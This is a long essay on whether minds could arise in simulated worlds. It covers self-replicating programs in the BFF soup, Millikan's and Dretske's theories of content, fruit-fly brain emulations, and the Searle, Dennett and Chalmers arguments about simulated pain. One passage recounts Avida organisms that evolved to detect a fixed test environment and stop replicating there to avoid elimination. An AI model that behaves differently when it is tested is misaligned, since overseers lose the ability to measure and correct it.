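Sims's program copied the winners, and Avida starts with an ancestor that a programmer wrote. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that starts with random programs and has no scoring to pick winners. Its "soup" holds 131,072 programs, each 64 bytes long, in a language called BFF, where only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random, joins the two in each pair end to end, runs the result and separates them again. The instructions can overwrite any part of the joined pair, so either program may change.

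In 40% of runs, programs that copy themselves onto their partners took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. These replicators appeared about as often when the researchers switched off random mutation, and only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues therefore concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another, not just from a lucky start or random mutation.

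The choice of rules for the soup strongly affects whether replicators arise. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, none appeared after billions of executions, although one that the researchers wrote by hand spread quickly. The shortest they could write took 60 bytes. None arose in a variant they designed either, even though it allows a 25-byte replicator.

Two members of that team later helped test the explanation. The 2024 experiments had detected replicators only after they had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that examines programs one at a time, and compared the soup with 64-byte programs drawn at random.

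| Source of new programs | Programs tested, on average, before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| The soup, with programs rewriting each other | 5,000,000 |
| Random draws, every byte value equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random draws, using the mix of bytes that the soup tends to write | 1,700,000 |
| Random draws, each byte having an even chance of being an instruction | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

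Plain random drawing finds replicators more slowly than the soup does, but drawing from a well-chosen mix finds them much faster. Slow mutation of existing programs can also outperform the soup if the mix is good enough. So the soup isn't an especially powerful way of finding replicators. Replicators still need interaction to spread, since programs that never meet can't copy themselves onto one another. The 2024 finding that replicators arise without a fitness function still holds, but the explanation of where they come from looks weaker.

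Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, asked whether such programs could evolve to do something besides copying. They divided 524,288 random programs, written in the machine code of the Z80, an old microprocessor, among 32 grids, each with its own mathematical formula. A program that calculated its grid's formula correctly was more likely to interact with another program, but it still had to copy itself.

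The earliest successful replicators filled all 32 of their bytes with copying instructions, and as they spread, the number of solved formulas fell. Later, a replicator that needed only a few bytes took over, which left room for calculation. This happened sooner when the programs had formulas to solve. Isolated populations consistently failed at the harder formulas, even with credit for partial progress. Populations succeeded when their programs occasionally met partners from other grids, because solutions to easy formulas could then serve as starting points for hard ones, much as simpler functions did in Avida.

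*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares the BFF replicators with the "numerical organisms" that Nils Barricelli studied in the 1950s, which also arose from local rules without anyone designing them. It notes that the interpreter, the program that runs BFF's instructions, never changes. The interpreter is part of that world's update rule, so the replicators evolve under fixed laws, as we appear to.

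### What an evolved state is about

Minds have states that are about things, such as a belief about a ledge or a fear of falling rocks. Philosophers use the word "content" for what a state is about. A map gets its content partly from the person who drew it, but no person gave the states of a frog's brain their content. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), proposed that content can come from history instead.

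They start from biological function. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because hearts exist today as a result of having pumped blood in earlier animals. When something small and dark crosses a frog's view, it triggers a brain state that makes the frog's tongue shoot out. Earlier frogs with this mechanism survived because the dark thing was often a fly. So the state is about flies, or food, and a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake. This explains how a state can be about something that isn't there, which is hard to explain if a state is about whatever happens to cause it.

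Millikan's version asks what must be present for the animal's response to succeed, so for her the frog's state is about food. Dretske's version starts from what a state reliably indicates, which seems to favour "small dark thing". He also thought that selection over generations was not enough for beliefs, and that they need a function the individual acquires by learning.

Lehman and colleagues describe a case from Avida in which Charles Ofria wanted to stop his organisms from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates held level for a while, then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received them. Something in these programs tracked the inputs, and it spread because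 organisms that responded to them escaped elimination. Its content is probably the inputs on Dretske's approach, and closer to "danger here" on Millikan's.

A simulated lineage can have the kind of history these accounts require. Lenski and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that evolution occurs wherever there is replication, variation and differential fitness. Digital organisms meet all three conditions. Earlier programs caused later ones to exist, and some left more copies because of what they did. Lehman and colleagues accordingly describe such systems as real instances of evolution. By contrast, a program that only calculates how fast a gene would spread through a population of rabbits has no such lineage, because nothing in the machine copies itself.

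A critic might reply that content in these systems comes from the programmer, who chose what to reward. This is more plausible for Sims's swimmers than for Bejjani and colleagues' agents, which nobody scored. It isn't decisive even for the swimmers, because breeders chose greyhounds for speed, and a greyhound's legs are still, among other things, for running fast.

Suppose an agent in a grid world evolves a state that occurs when food is ahead and makes the agent move forward. On Millikan's account, the state is about something ahead that restores energy, because that is what its ancestors' successes had in common, rather than about the memory cell where the host computer records the food as a number. Over thousands of generations the computer will have stored food in many different cells, and it could move all of its data elsewhere without affecting any creature. Similarly, the frog's state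 isn't about atoms, even though a fly consists of them.

The account can't show that the simulated food is real. If Chalmers is right, the food is a digital object, and the creature tracks one thing that can be described as either "food" or a "data structure". If Beisbart is right, the food is part of a fiction, and the creature's state can at most track the hardware processes that determine what happens in that fiction. The case of the BFF soup is simpler because it has no food. Its programs read and overwrite bytes, so if anything in a replicator has content, that content is about bytes.

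### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and seems to recognise Davidson's friends. Davidson denied that Swampman could recognise anyone, since he had never met them, or mean anything by the word "house". Davidson's reasons concerned how a speaker learns words. Millikan's account, which relies on natural selection, gives a similar result, because Swampman has no ancestors and so nothing in his head has a function.

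Knierim and colleagues drew programs at random, and each one that turned out to copy itself was a very simple digital relative of Swampman. Suppose a second program is the same in every byte but descends from a thousand generations of copiers. The two will behave identically from then on. On Millikan's account, however, certain instructions in the program with ancestors have the function of copying, while the same instructions in the drawn program merely happen to copy. If the drawn program gets into a soup and spreads, its descendants will begin to acquire functions.

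The same applies to creatures with brains. If a programmer filled the memory with random numbers that happened to describe a full-grown animal, the animal's states would at first be about nothing. If an evolved creature were saved to a file and loaded a year later, its states would still be about something, because the loaded numbers result from the creature's evolution.

Many philosophers find it hard to believe that Swampman's states have no content, and conclude that content depends on how a brain works now rather than on its history. Millikan has replied that her theory describes what actual minds are, much as chemistry describes what water is, so an imaginary case doesn't refute it. Creatures that evolve in a simulation have both a selection history and a present organisation, so their states could have content on either view, provided that their brains are complex enough.

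Having content differs from having experiences, so someone can deny that Swampman has thoughts about his house and still believe that it hurts when he stubs his toe. Dretske disagreed. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), he argued that experiences are representations that get their functions from natural selection, and he accepted that Swampman would feel nothing. If he was right, a long evolutionary history would give simulated creatures much of what they need for experience. Most functionalists would instead ask whether some state plays the role of pain in Swampman today. For them, evolution matters only as a way of producing a brain with such states. Biological naturalists think that neither a selection history nor the right functional role is enough for experience by itself.

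The experiments show that simulated laws can shape bodies and behaviour, and make it plausible that such laws could shape mental content too. They do not establish that any creature had an experience. No digitally evolved creature is widely held to be conscious, and on most views the existing ones are poor candidates. Even the agents that evolved to forage by sight have networks of at most about 25,000 adjustable numbers and no memory, so they retain no trace of an attacker once it is out of view.

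## How does a world in which brains evolve differ from a simulation that copies a brain?

A fruit fly's brain has about 50 million synapses, some 2,000 times the number of adjustable parameters in the largest of those foraging agents. A programmer who wants a richer brain in a simulated world can let evolution run for longer, which gives an emergent simulation, or copy an existing brain, which gives a reductive one.

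The terms "reductive simulation" and "emergent simulation" are not standard. Neuroscientists usually call a complete reductive simulation a whole-brain emulation, and novelists call it an upload. Work on emergent simulations is mostly called artificial life, a term that also covers many programs in which programmers write the creatures' control systems directly.

### Minds that run as separate programs

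Chalmers (1990), in *How Cartesian Dualism Might Have Been True*, describes a design that fits neither category well. One program simulates an environment, while other code models the thoughts and decisions of the beings that move through it. Genetic algorithms, which copy and vary the more successful designs, improve the minds until rational beings evolve. These beings study their surroundings and work out the physics of their world. Their own minds don't obey that physics, although the beings may assume they do. Their thinking takes place in a computer outside their world, under rules they can't observe, so if they opened one of their own heads, they would find nothing inside.

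If the toy creature had a mind of this kind, the force in its legs would be a number that the mind program sends to the update rule. A physicist in that world could predict falling stones exactly, but when a creature jumped, she would find no earlier event in her world that produced the push. Shaking or heating the creature's head would not change its decisions unless the programmer had added code to make that happen. She might well conclude that minds are not made of matter but can move it, which is roughly what René Descartes believed about people. Chalmers takes this to show that Descartes's view, Cartesian dualism, is less outlandish than philosophers tend to suppose.

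She would be right about her own world. An outsider would add that its stones and minds both run on a computer made of ordinary matter, so the dualism is only between two pieces of software.

Many creatures that researchers have evolved are built this way. In the simulation by Gupta and colleagues, a physics engine moves the head and limbs, and separate code runs the neural network, so the head is empty. Avida's organisms and the replicators in the BFF soup are closer to the emergent design. A BFF replicator is made of the same kind of bytes as everything around it, and another program can overwrite it.

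In *How cartesian dualism might be true*, the philosopher Huenemann changes Chalmers's story so that when the beings look inside their heads, they find virtual neurons and chemicals that explain all their behaviour by the laws of their world. Huenemann thinks they should then be materialists, although they would be missing the very big truth that they exist in a simulation. One reader of his post replied that the beings would simply be right, because they have discovered what their universe is made of, and whoever runs the simulation is irrelevant unless they interfere.

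I think the answer depends on what the virtual neurons do. They might only be a display that a separate mind program lights up to match its decisions. A surgeon could then discover this by cutting a nerve and seeing the arm still move. The programmer could hide this better by making the mind program read the neurons at every step and respond to any damage exactly as a brain would. But then changing the neurons would change what the creature does, so by Woodward's test they cause its behaviour. The mind program would be a roundabout way of computing a brain, and the creatures' materialism would be true of their world.

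### What an emergent simulation needs

The laws of an emergent simulation must stay the same long enough for selection to work and must allow structures that copy themselves with small inherited errors. Replicators failed to appear in SUBLEQ, which shows that even these conditions depend on the choice of rules. Nervous systems also need a material that can carry signals from one part of a body to another and that those signals can change in a lasting way. Without such a material, no creature could withdraw a foot from something sharp or learn to avoid it next time.

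Brains must also be made of the same simulated material as rocks and follow the same rule. If a rock crushes a creature's head, the creature should stop thinking because the rock damaged the material inside, without any line of code that ends thought when a head is crushed. And the programmer must not write in a mind, whether as a ready-made neural network or as a starting state that happens to contain a finished brain.

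Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) imagines a world in which brains evolve. Its Autoverse is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, with an invented chemistry built on top. Hobbyists fill tiny Autoverse environments with a designed bacterium and struggle to make it evolve. Much later, on a far larger computer, life on a whole Autoverse planet evolves into intelligent swarms of insect-like creatures. The novel also has "Copies", scanned human brains that live in a patchwork virtual reality. The program computes only what an inhabitant might notice, so a mirror nobody is looking at is reduced to a single value. This shortcut works for Copies because their brains were complete before the simulation began. It is riskier in a world where life has yet to evolve, because the program might skip the place where life would have started.

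### The cost of running evolution again

Simulating every puddle takes a great deal of computing. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated what it would cost to repeat the evolution of human intelligence, counting only nervous systems. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, roughly 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to allow for other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of the neuron's life. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would have to run a billion times faster than life does:

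10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations per second × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second

The most detailed neuron models would require about 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom's published range begins at 10³¹, but the least demanding models they mention need about one operation per neuron per second, which gives a total of 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. A century of progress at that rate would make the supercomputer about 10¹⁵ times faster, bringing it to 10³¹, still a thousand times too slow for the least demanding models.

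Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar estimate for a different purpose. She wanted to know how much computation might go into training an AI system that could transform the world economy, and evolution gave her a high benchmark. Her typical ancestor is as simple as a nematode worm, whose nervous system she puts at 10⁴ operations per second. She assumes 10²¹ such animals at any time, over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons first evolved:

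10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations

Cotra's figure is a total number of operations, whereas Shulman and Bostrom give operations per second. Over a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, their simple-neuron figure comes to 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations, about 3,000 times Cotra's total. Even Cotra's total would take a computer that does 10²¹ operations a second about 3 trillion years.

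Both estimates leave out bodies, food, soil and weather. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a faithful copy of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence, and suggest an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning. That may suit someone who only wants an intelligent program, but it helps less if brains have to arise from low-level laws, because the computer must then simulate the material that brains are made of. Cotra notes that, for early animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

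*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collected later criticisms of Cotra's figure. Jennifer Lin had argued that rerunning evolution would need a complex environment, a wide range of possible brain designs, and bodies to connect the brains to the environment. Others had estimated some of what the figure left out, and Ahuja and Schmidt added their own estimate, shown in the third row here.

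| What the estimate covers | Total operations |
|---|---|
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |
| All the computing that the sunlight reaching Earth could power, at the theoretical limit of efficiency | 10⁴⁵ |
| The same sunlight, converted as efficiently as a human body converts its food | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| The whole Earth, simulated molecule by molecule | 10⁶⁰ |

The sunlight figures are of limited use here. They cap how much computing living things could have done, but a host computer may need a huge number of operations to imitate something a molecule does once. Ahuja and Schmidt similarly distinguish what evolution took from what simulating it would take. The estimates they collected for the environment alone run from about 10²⁸ operations, which would barely change Cotra's total, to 10⁶⁰, which would make the computation for the brains negligible. The right figure depends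 on the least detailed world in which intelligence could still evolve. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours trying to work out what such a world would be like and made little progress.

Rerunning evolution once might not produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone who wonders how often intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did, even if that happens on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. But natural selection is also inefficient, partly because of contests between parasites and immune systems, and they think avoiding such waste could cut the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or even 10²⁵. No one has a good estimate of the computation needed for an invented world with its own physics.

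### What a reductive simulation needs

Copying a brain avoids having to simulate its evolution, but someone has to measure the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation research into studying neural activity, mapping the brain's wiring, and simulating brains on computers. Before making a copy, the programmer has to decide how much detail to include.

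A common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its charge rises with each input and leaks away over time. When the charge reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the charge returns to zero. Suppose the threshold is 10, each step adds 3, and a tenth of the existing charge leaks away between steps. The charge rises from 3 to 5.7, then 8.13, then about 10.3, so the neuron fires on the fourth step.

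Suppose the leak in the real neuron depends on a chemical that the programmer left out. If the leak rises to a fifth, the real neuron fires on the fifth step. If it rises to three tenths, the neuron never fires, because the charge approaches 10 without reaching it. The simulated neuron still fires every four steps. Firing patterns in this brain are not causally closed, meaning that earlier firings are not enough to predict later ones.

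The online essay *Is the mind a program?* argues that reproducing a person's experience on a practical computer would require a description of the brain that is simple enough to run, causally closed, and complete enough to determine what the person experiences, and that there is probably no such description. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that the same program can run on many machines, but a brain runs only one program and gains nothing from the separation. Natural selection also builds new abilities out of whatever is already there. For instance, the molecule ATP supplies cells with energy, but it also carries signals between brain cells, and one of its breakdown products makes neurons less likely to fire.

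Readers objected that nothing is perfectly closed, not even a laptop, and that ATP's fluctuations might be noise that the brain can easily tolerate. The author replied that there are so many candidate mechanisms that at least one probably matters. Without measurements of the size of these effects, it is hard to say who is right. In any case, the essay disputes the claim that a copy would have the same experience as the original, and a rough copy's experiences might differ somewhat.

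An emergent simulation avoids this difficulty because its update rule already covers any simulated chemical that affects how an evolved brain fires. But a programmer who wanted to copy that brain neuron by neuron would have to ask the same questions about it that neuroscientists ask about ours.

Once someone copying a brain has chosen a level of detail, she must measure the brain's parts, give the copy a body and surroundings, and find a way to check it against the original.

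### Worms, flies and mice

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists published a map of their connections in 1986, but simulating the worm has proved hard. In 2024, a team in Beijing modelled 136 of those neurons in a simulated body that wriggled towards food. The map doesn't include the strengths of the connections, so the team had to adjust them until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

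Work on the fruit fly has moved faster. In 2024, Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned a connectome, or wiring map, of the adult fly's brain into a simulation. As Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a connectome gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, but not the strength or delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of each cell, so they had to make many assumptions. They gave all neurons the same threshold, timing and other settings. They calculated each connection's strength by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error.

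When the team activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the model nevertheless correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which ones flies need to start feeding, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Since so little was adjusted by hand, much of this accuracy must come from the wiring. Futurism also reports that the model predicted the fly's motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, but the passage it quotes is about neurons, and the model had no body at the time.

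A startup, Eon Systems, has since given the fly brain model a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports the company's claim that the brain emulation is complete. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more cautious. It describes a body with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a real fly, in a standard physics engine. The brain model and the body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust collects on them, and then eats.

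Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, work out how to move the legs, and the brain model only determines when the simulated fly walks, turns or grooms. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and Eon uses a handful of them. The team manually set how strongly each one affects movements, such as the speed of a turn. The simulated fly has a model of its visual system, but what it sees has little effect on what it does. It doesn't get hungry, and it can't learn. Eon therefore warns against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone could reproduce everything a fly does.

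This fly also resembles the beings in Chalmers's story because its brain and body run as separate programs. The physics engine contains no neurons, so a rock could crush the virtual head without changing the brain model, unless someone had written code to connect the head to the model.

Lifelike behaviour sometimes reveals hardly anything about the quality of a copy. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) reports that he, Bingni Brunton and two colleagues attached a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. They trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly, even though worms have no legs. Tuthill and his colleagues conclude that such a model can behave realistically without being biologically realistic.

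Their result weakens the evidence from the walking of Eon's fly, because trained controllers produced that walking too. It does less to weaken the evidence from feeding and grooming, which began when the brain model activated neurons that biologists already connect with those behaviours. A better test is to intervene in the brain model. If silencing a certain neuron stops a real fly from grooming, silencing its counterpart should stop the simulated fly too, and silencing other neurons should not.

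Newer maps of the fly's nervous system should reduce the guesswork. A recent connectome of a male fly includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes another map, from June 2026, that traces how the nervous system connects with the rest of the body. The male connectome also prompted many videos of fly brains playing computer games. Mineault checked the source code he could find, and most of these demonstrations did not run the whole loop from senses to movement. The creator of one, in which a fly brain plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, admitted that it works on only one song and makes little use of what the fly sees.

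No one has yet made a complete wiring map of a mouse brain that could be simulated. In 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a map of about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, including roughly half a billion synapses. Later that year, American and Japanese researchers ran a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They built it from data about types of cells and their typical connections, so it does not copy any particular mouse's brain. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse brain next. According to Futurism, a mouse brain has more than 500 times as many neurons as a fly's.

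### Weak and strong emergence

All the parts and connections in these copies came from their makers or their makers' measurements. An evolved brain, by contrast, can seem to bring something new into the world. Philosophers distinguish a weak and a strong version of this idea.

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau calls a feature weakly emergent if it follows from the low-level rules and the starting state, but can be worked out only by running the simulation. Falling in the toy world isn't weakly emergent, because the formula 0.05 × n × (n + 1) gives the distance a body has fallen after n steps (50,050 after 1,000 steps) without calculating the steps in between. No such formula is known for whether a population in Avida will evolve EQU, so the researchers had to run the simulation to find out. Brains that evolved from low-level laws would almost certainly be weakly emergent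 too.

No one could deduce a strongly emergent feature from the low-level facts, even in principle. Some philosophers add that a whole with such a feature has new powers to move its parts in ways that the low-level laws alone would not. A simulated brain can't have such powers, because the host computer calculates each state from the update rule. The brain's particles could leave the course set by that rule only if the machine broke down or someone interfered.

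Human brains might have causal powers that don't follow from low-level physics. There is no good evidence that they do, but if they do, a simulation based only on our low-level physics would get brains wrong, however long it ran. A reductive simulation based on measurements of whole neurons could do better, because those measurements would include the effects of the extra powers. Its builders could write these effects into the model without knowing where they came from.

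In *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006), Chalmers argues that consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. He thinks that no one could deduce what a brain's experiences are like even from complete knowledge of its physics, and that further laws of nature connect the physics to the experiences. If so, an evolved creature might have experiences even though experience is not part of the update rule. But Chalmers also thinks that these further laws depend on how a system is organised, so they would apply equally to a copy with the same organisation.

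### Would an exact copy lack anything?

Three steps into its fall, the toy creature is at a height of 19.4 with a velocity of −3.0. If the programmer starts a second creature in a separate run with the same two numbers, both creatures will be at 19.0 after the next step. The update rule uses only the present state, so it makes no difference that the first creature fell from 20 and the second didn't. If the rule also used earlier heights, the computer would have to store them as part of the present state, and the programmer would have to copy them too. The same goes for any random numbers the rule uses.

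A world with brains in it would work in the same way. Suppose a creature evolves over billions of steps, and another programmer then enters every number in its world by hand and runs the same rule. From then on, the two creatures do the same things at the same moments. The copy remembers a childhood that never happened, but the memory guides its behaviour exactly as the original's does. Any intervention, such as silencing a neuron or halving gravity, has the same effect on both, because what a state can cause doesn't depend on whether it was reached by evolution.

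The remaining difference between the evolved creature and its exact copy is their history. On Millikan's account, history affects what the creatures' states are about, and on Dretske's it affects whether they have experiences. How a brain arose may also affect how confident an outsider should be that it is conscious. But anyone who thinks that the evolved creature feels pain and the copy doesn't must accept that experience can depend on past events that have left no trace in the present. If someone mixed up the two files, no examination of the creatures could reveal which was in pain. Anyone who rejects this dependence on the past must conclude that both creatures feel pain or that neither does.

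Real copies would rarely be exact, though. To save computing power, a programmer might replace an evolved brain's simulated chemistry with integrate-and-fire neurons. This would change both the state and the rule, and the copy would sometimes fire on the fourth step where the original fires on the fifth. The difference may not matter much if experience depends only on the broad pattern of firing. But if experience depends on the chemistry, the copy might feel nothing, because it lacks that chemistry and not because it is a copy. Creatures that evolved in a world without such chemistry might feel nothing for the same reason.

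## Is a simulated mind like a simulated storm?

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, thinks a simulated mind is no more a real mind than a simulated storm is a real storm. Nobody expects a simulated five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood, he writes, or supposes that "a computer simulation of a rainstorm will leave us all drenched". He sees no more reason to suppose that a simulation of understanding understands anything. He thinks the same applies to love and pain, and that people who expect a simulation to produce the real thing have confused simulation with duplication.

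Searle denies only that a machine could think simply because it runs the right program. A program with the right inputs and outputs can simulate lactation without producing any milk. He accepts that machines can think, because he counts brains as machines, and he allows that Martians might think with a different chemistry. He compares finding out which materials can do a brain's work to finding out whether anything besides chlorophyll can carry out photosynthesis.

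The storm illustrates this view but doesn't prove it, because a mind might differ from a storm in this respect. Searle's argument for treating them alike is the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols with one another. His answers to written questions are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle also considers a program that copies the firing at every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, which would be a reductive simulation. He imagines the program run by a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system produces the right answers, but Searle finds it absurd to say that the man, the pipes or the two together understand Chinese.

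A clerk with enough paper could work out an entire simulated world in the same way, brains included. The claim is that a creature hit by a rock would feel pain, not that the clerk would. Like the host computer, he only carries out the steps. Searle answers the corresponding point about Chinese by having the man memorise the rules and work in his head. Everything in the system is then inside the man, who still doesn't understand a word. This reply isn't decisive, because something inside a person can have a property that the person lacks, just as a man who weighs 80 kilograms may have a kidney that weighs 150 grams.

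Searle's other answer, which is harder to dismiss, is that a stomach also takes things in, transforms them and passes them on, and someone could describe this as running a program. Anyone who thinks there is a mind in the clerk's calculation has to explain why there isn't one in the stomach.

### Describing pain and producing it

Dennett (1978) had already used the example of a simulated hurricane in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*. A meteorologist's program takes in descriptions of the weather and produces descriptions of what the hurricane will do. Dennett writes that expecting to get wet from the program would be like "cowering before the word 'lion'".

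Dennett then imagines a program of the same kind for pain. The user types that an anvil has dropped two feet onto someone's left foot, and the program prints that the victim hops about on the other foot, screaming. A sceptic complains that this covers only outward behaviour, so the programmer adds the firing of nerve fibres and the laying down of a memory. The sceptic says the pain itself is missing, so the programmer adds a line saying there is a pain in the left foot. When the sceptic asks what the pain is like, the programmer adds that it starts as a dull pressure and builds to hot, stabbing flashes. The sceptic is still not satisfied. Dennett thinks that the sceptic wanted a machine that does something, and that adding more description will not turn the program into one.

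So Dennett connects the program to a robot that trembles, whimpers and ducks falling objects. The sceptic can still say that the robot isn't in pain. Dennett explains the paper's title by arguing that our ordinary idea of pain is incoherent, so no robot could meet all its conditions at once. He expected a good theory of pain to change the idea, and thought people might then accept that a robot built to fit the theory feels pain.

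A creature in a closed world falls between the printout and the robot. Dennett notices the difficulty in a footnote about a program by Terry Winograd, which moved blocks around in a world that existed only inside the computer. When the program put a cube on a table, it was unclear whether it was doing something or describing something. The interventions on the toy world suggest part of an answer. If someone deletes the printed line about stabbing flashes, the victim in Dennett's program hops exactly as before. But if the programmer overwrites the state that makes an injured simulated creature limp, the creature puts its weight back on the foot. The state therefore helps cause the limp, but a state can do that without anyone feeling it.

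### Wet for whom?

The best-known reply to the comparison with storms is in Hofstadter's dialogue *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981), reprinted that year in his and Dennett's anthology *The Mind's I*. Chris, a physics student, points out that a simulated hurricane doesn't flood the machine room. Sandy, a philosophy student, answers that a detailed enough program could put simulated people in the hurricane's path. Sandy says they would feel its wind and rain as we feel ours, and to them the hurricane would be real.

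The toy world shows what is right about this. At gravity 5, the creature of mass 2 needs a force of 10 to stand, and its legs can push with 15. If its coat soaks up rain with a mass of 1.2, it needs a force of 16 and collapses. The computer stays dry, but we have no reason to look for the water there, since the rain falls on the creature's coat inside the simulation. Likewise, we shouldn't expect a creature's pain to appear as something pain-like in the computer's circuits.

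But the rain would weigh down a simulated sponge in the same way, and nobody thinks the sponge would feel wet. Sandy's claim that the simulated people would feel the rain assumes that they feel something, which is what Searle denies. The storm can feel wet only if someone in the simulation is conscious. So someone who already believes the simulated people are conscious needn't worry that the machine room stays dry, but Sandy's reply gives a doubter no reason to think they are conscious.

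Pat, the third student in Hofstadter's dialogue, makes a similar complaint. Sandy has compared reading a computer's memory to listening to Morse code on the radio, where we have to decode the beeps before we can recognise the person sending them. Pat replies that decoding the beeps reveals a person only because a real person is sending them, whereas the computer may contain only a shadow with nothing casting it.

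Calculation, which Sandy brings up earlier in the dialogue, is a better example than the weather. Sandy suggests that if simulations are never the real thing, then computers don't really calculate either. Pat is reluctant to call their calculations fake, since the answers are right. Someone who simulates a pocket calculator and types in 7 + 5 gets 12, and has really added the numbers. After the exchange about Morse code, Sandy admits that it is rather silly to call a simulated hurricane a hurricane, but insists that simulated thought is very different. Sandy argues that many different brains can think, so what counts is "the abstract pattern, not the medium".

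### Fires and logic gates

Some simulated things are real and others aren't, so Searle's comparison can't settle the question by itself. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* offers a useful test for telling the two apart, based on the idea that a scientific model consists of mathematics and an interpretation. The interpretation specifies what measurable property each variable stands for and what physical process makes it change. A simulation only has to match the mathematics, while a duplicate must also have the specified properties and undergo the specified process.

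The paper's example is a forest fire on a grid, where each square holds a 0 for bare ground, a 1 for a tree or a 2 for a burning tree. At each step, a tree next to a burning tree catches fire, and a burning tree turns into bare ground. A laptop can store each square as a pair of electrical charges that change according to this rule. Nothing in the laptop burns, so it simulates the fire without duplicating it. Students could also put candles on a chessboard and light them by hand, following the same rule. The candles would burn, but the students would be spreading the fire, so this wouldn't be a duplicate either. If they instead used matches placed close enough together for one to light the next, the result would be a duplicate of a forest fire by the standards of that model.

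An AND gate is different from a storm. It outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Most gates represent these values with voltages, but some use magnetism. The model of an AND gate doesn't specify either, so a gate of one kind duplicates a gate of the other.

David Chalmers draws the same distinction for minds with his idea of an organisational invariant. A system's organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the present states of the others and on any input. A property is an organisational invariant if every system with the same organisation has it. Digestion is not an invariant, because metal parts could copy the pattern of interactions in a gut without breaking down any food, and neither is wetness. Containing a causal loop, in which A affects B and B affects A, is an invariant, because any system with the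 same organisation also contains such a loop. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers argues that consciousness is an organisational invariant too.

This is a stronger claim than functionalism in general. A heart is defined by what it does, so a steel pump can be one, but a simulated heart pumps no blood. Likewise, someone could define pain by its causal role and still deny that simulated creatures have it, if that role must include damage to real tissue and signals to real muscles. But experience doesn't seem to need these from moment to moment. People feel pain in amputated legs, and dreamers see things with their eyes shut. This suggests that a simulation could supply the body and its surroundings, though it doesn't show that one could supply the brain.

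### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers gives his main argument that it could do so in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of bright red. He starts by assuming, contrary to his own view, that a brain made of silicon chips would feel nothing even if it were organised exactly like a human brain.

Joe, a healthy man, is watching a basketball game. A surgeon replaces one of his neurons with a chip that receives the same signals and fires exactly when the neuron would have, so the neighbouring neurons carry on as before. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one, until all of the roughly 86 billion are gone. Joe's muscles receive the same signals throughout, so he behaves as he would have without the surgery. When someone asks about the players' shirts, he says they are bright red.

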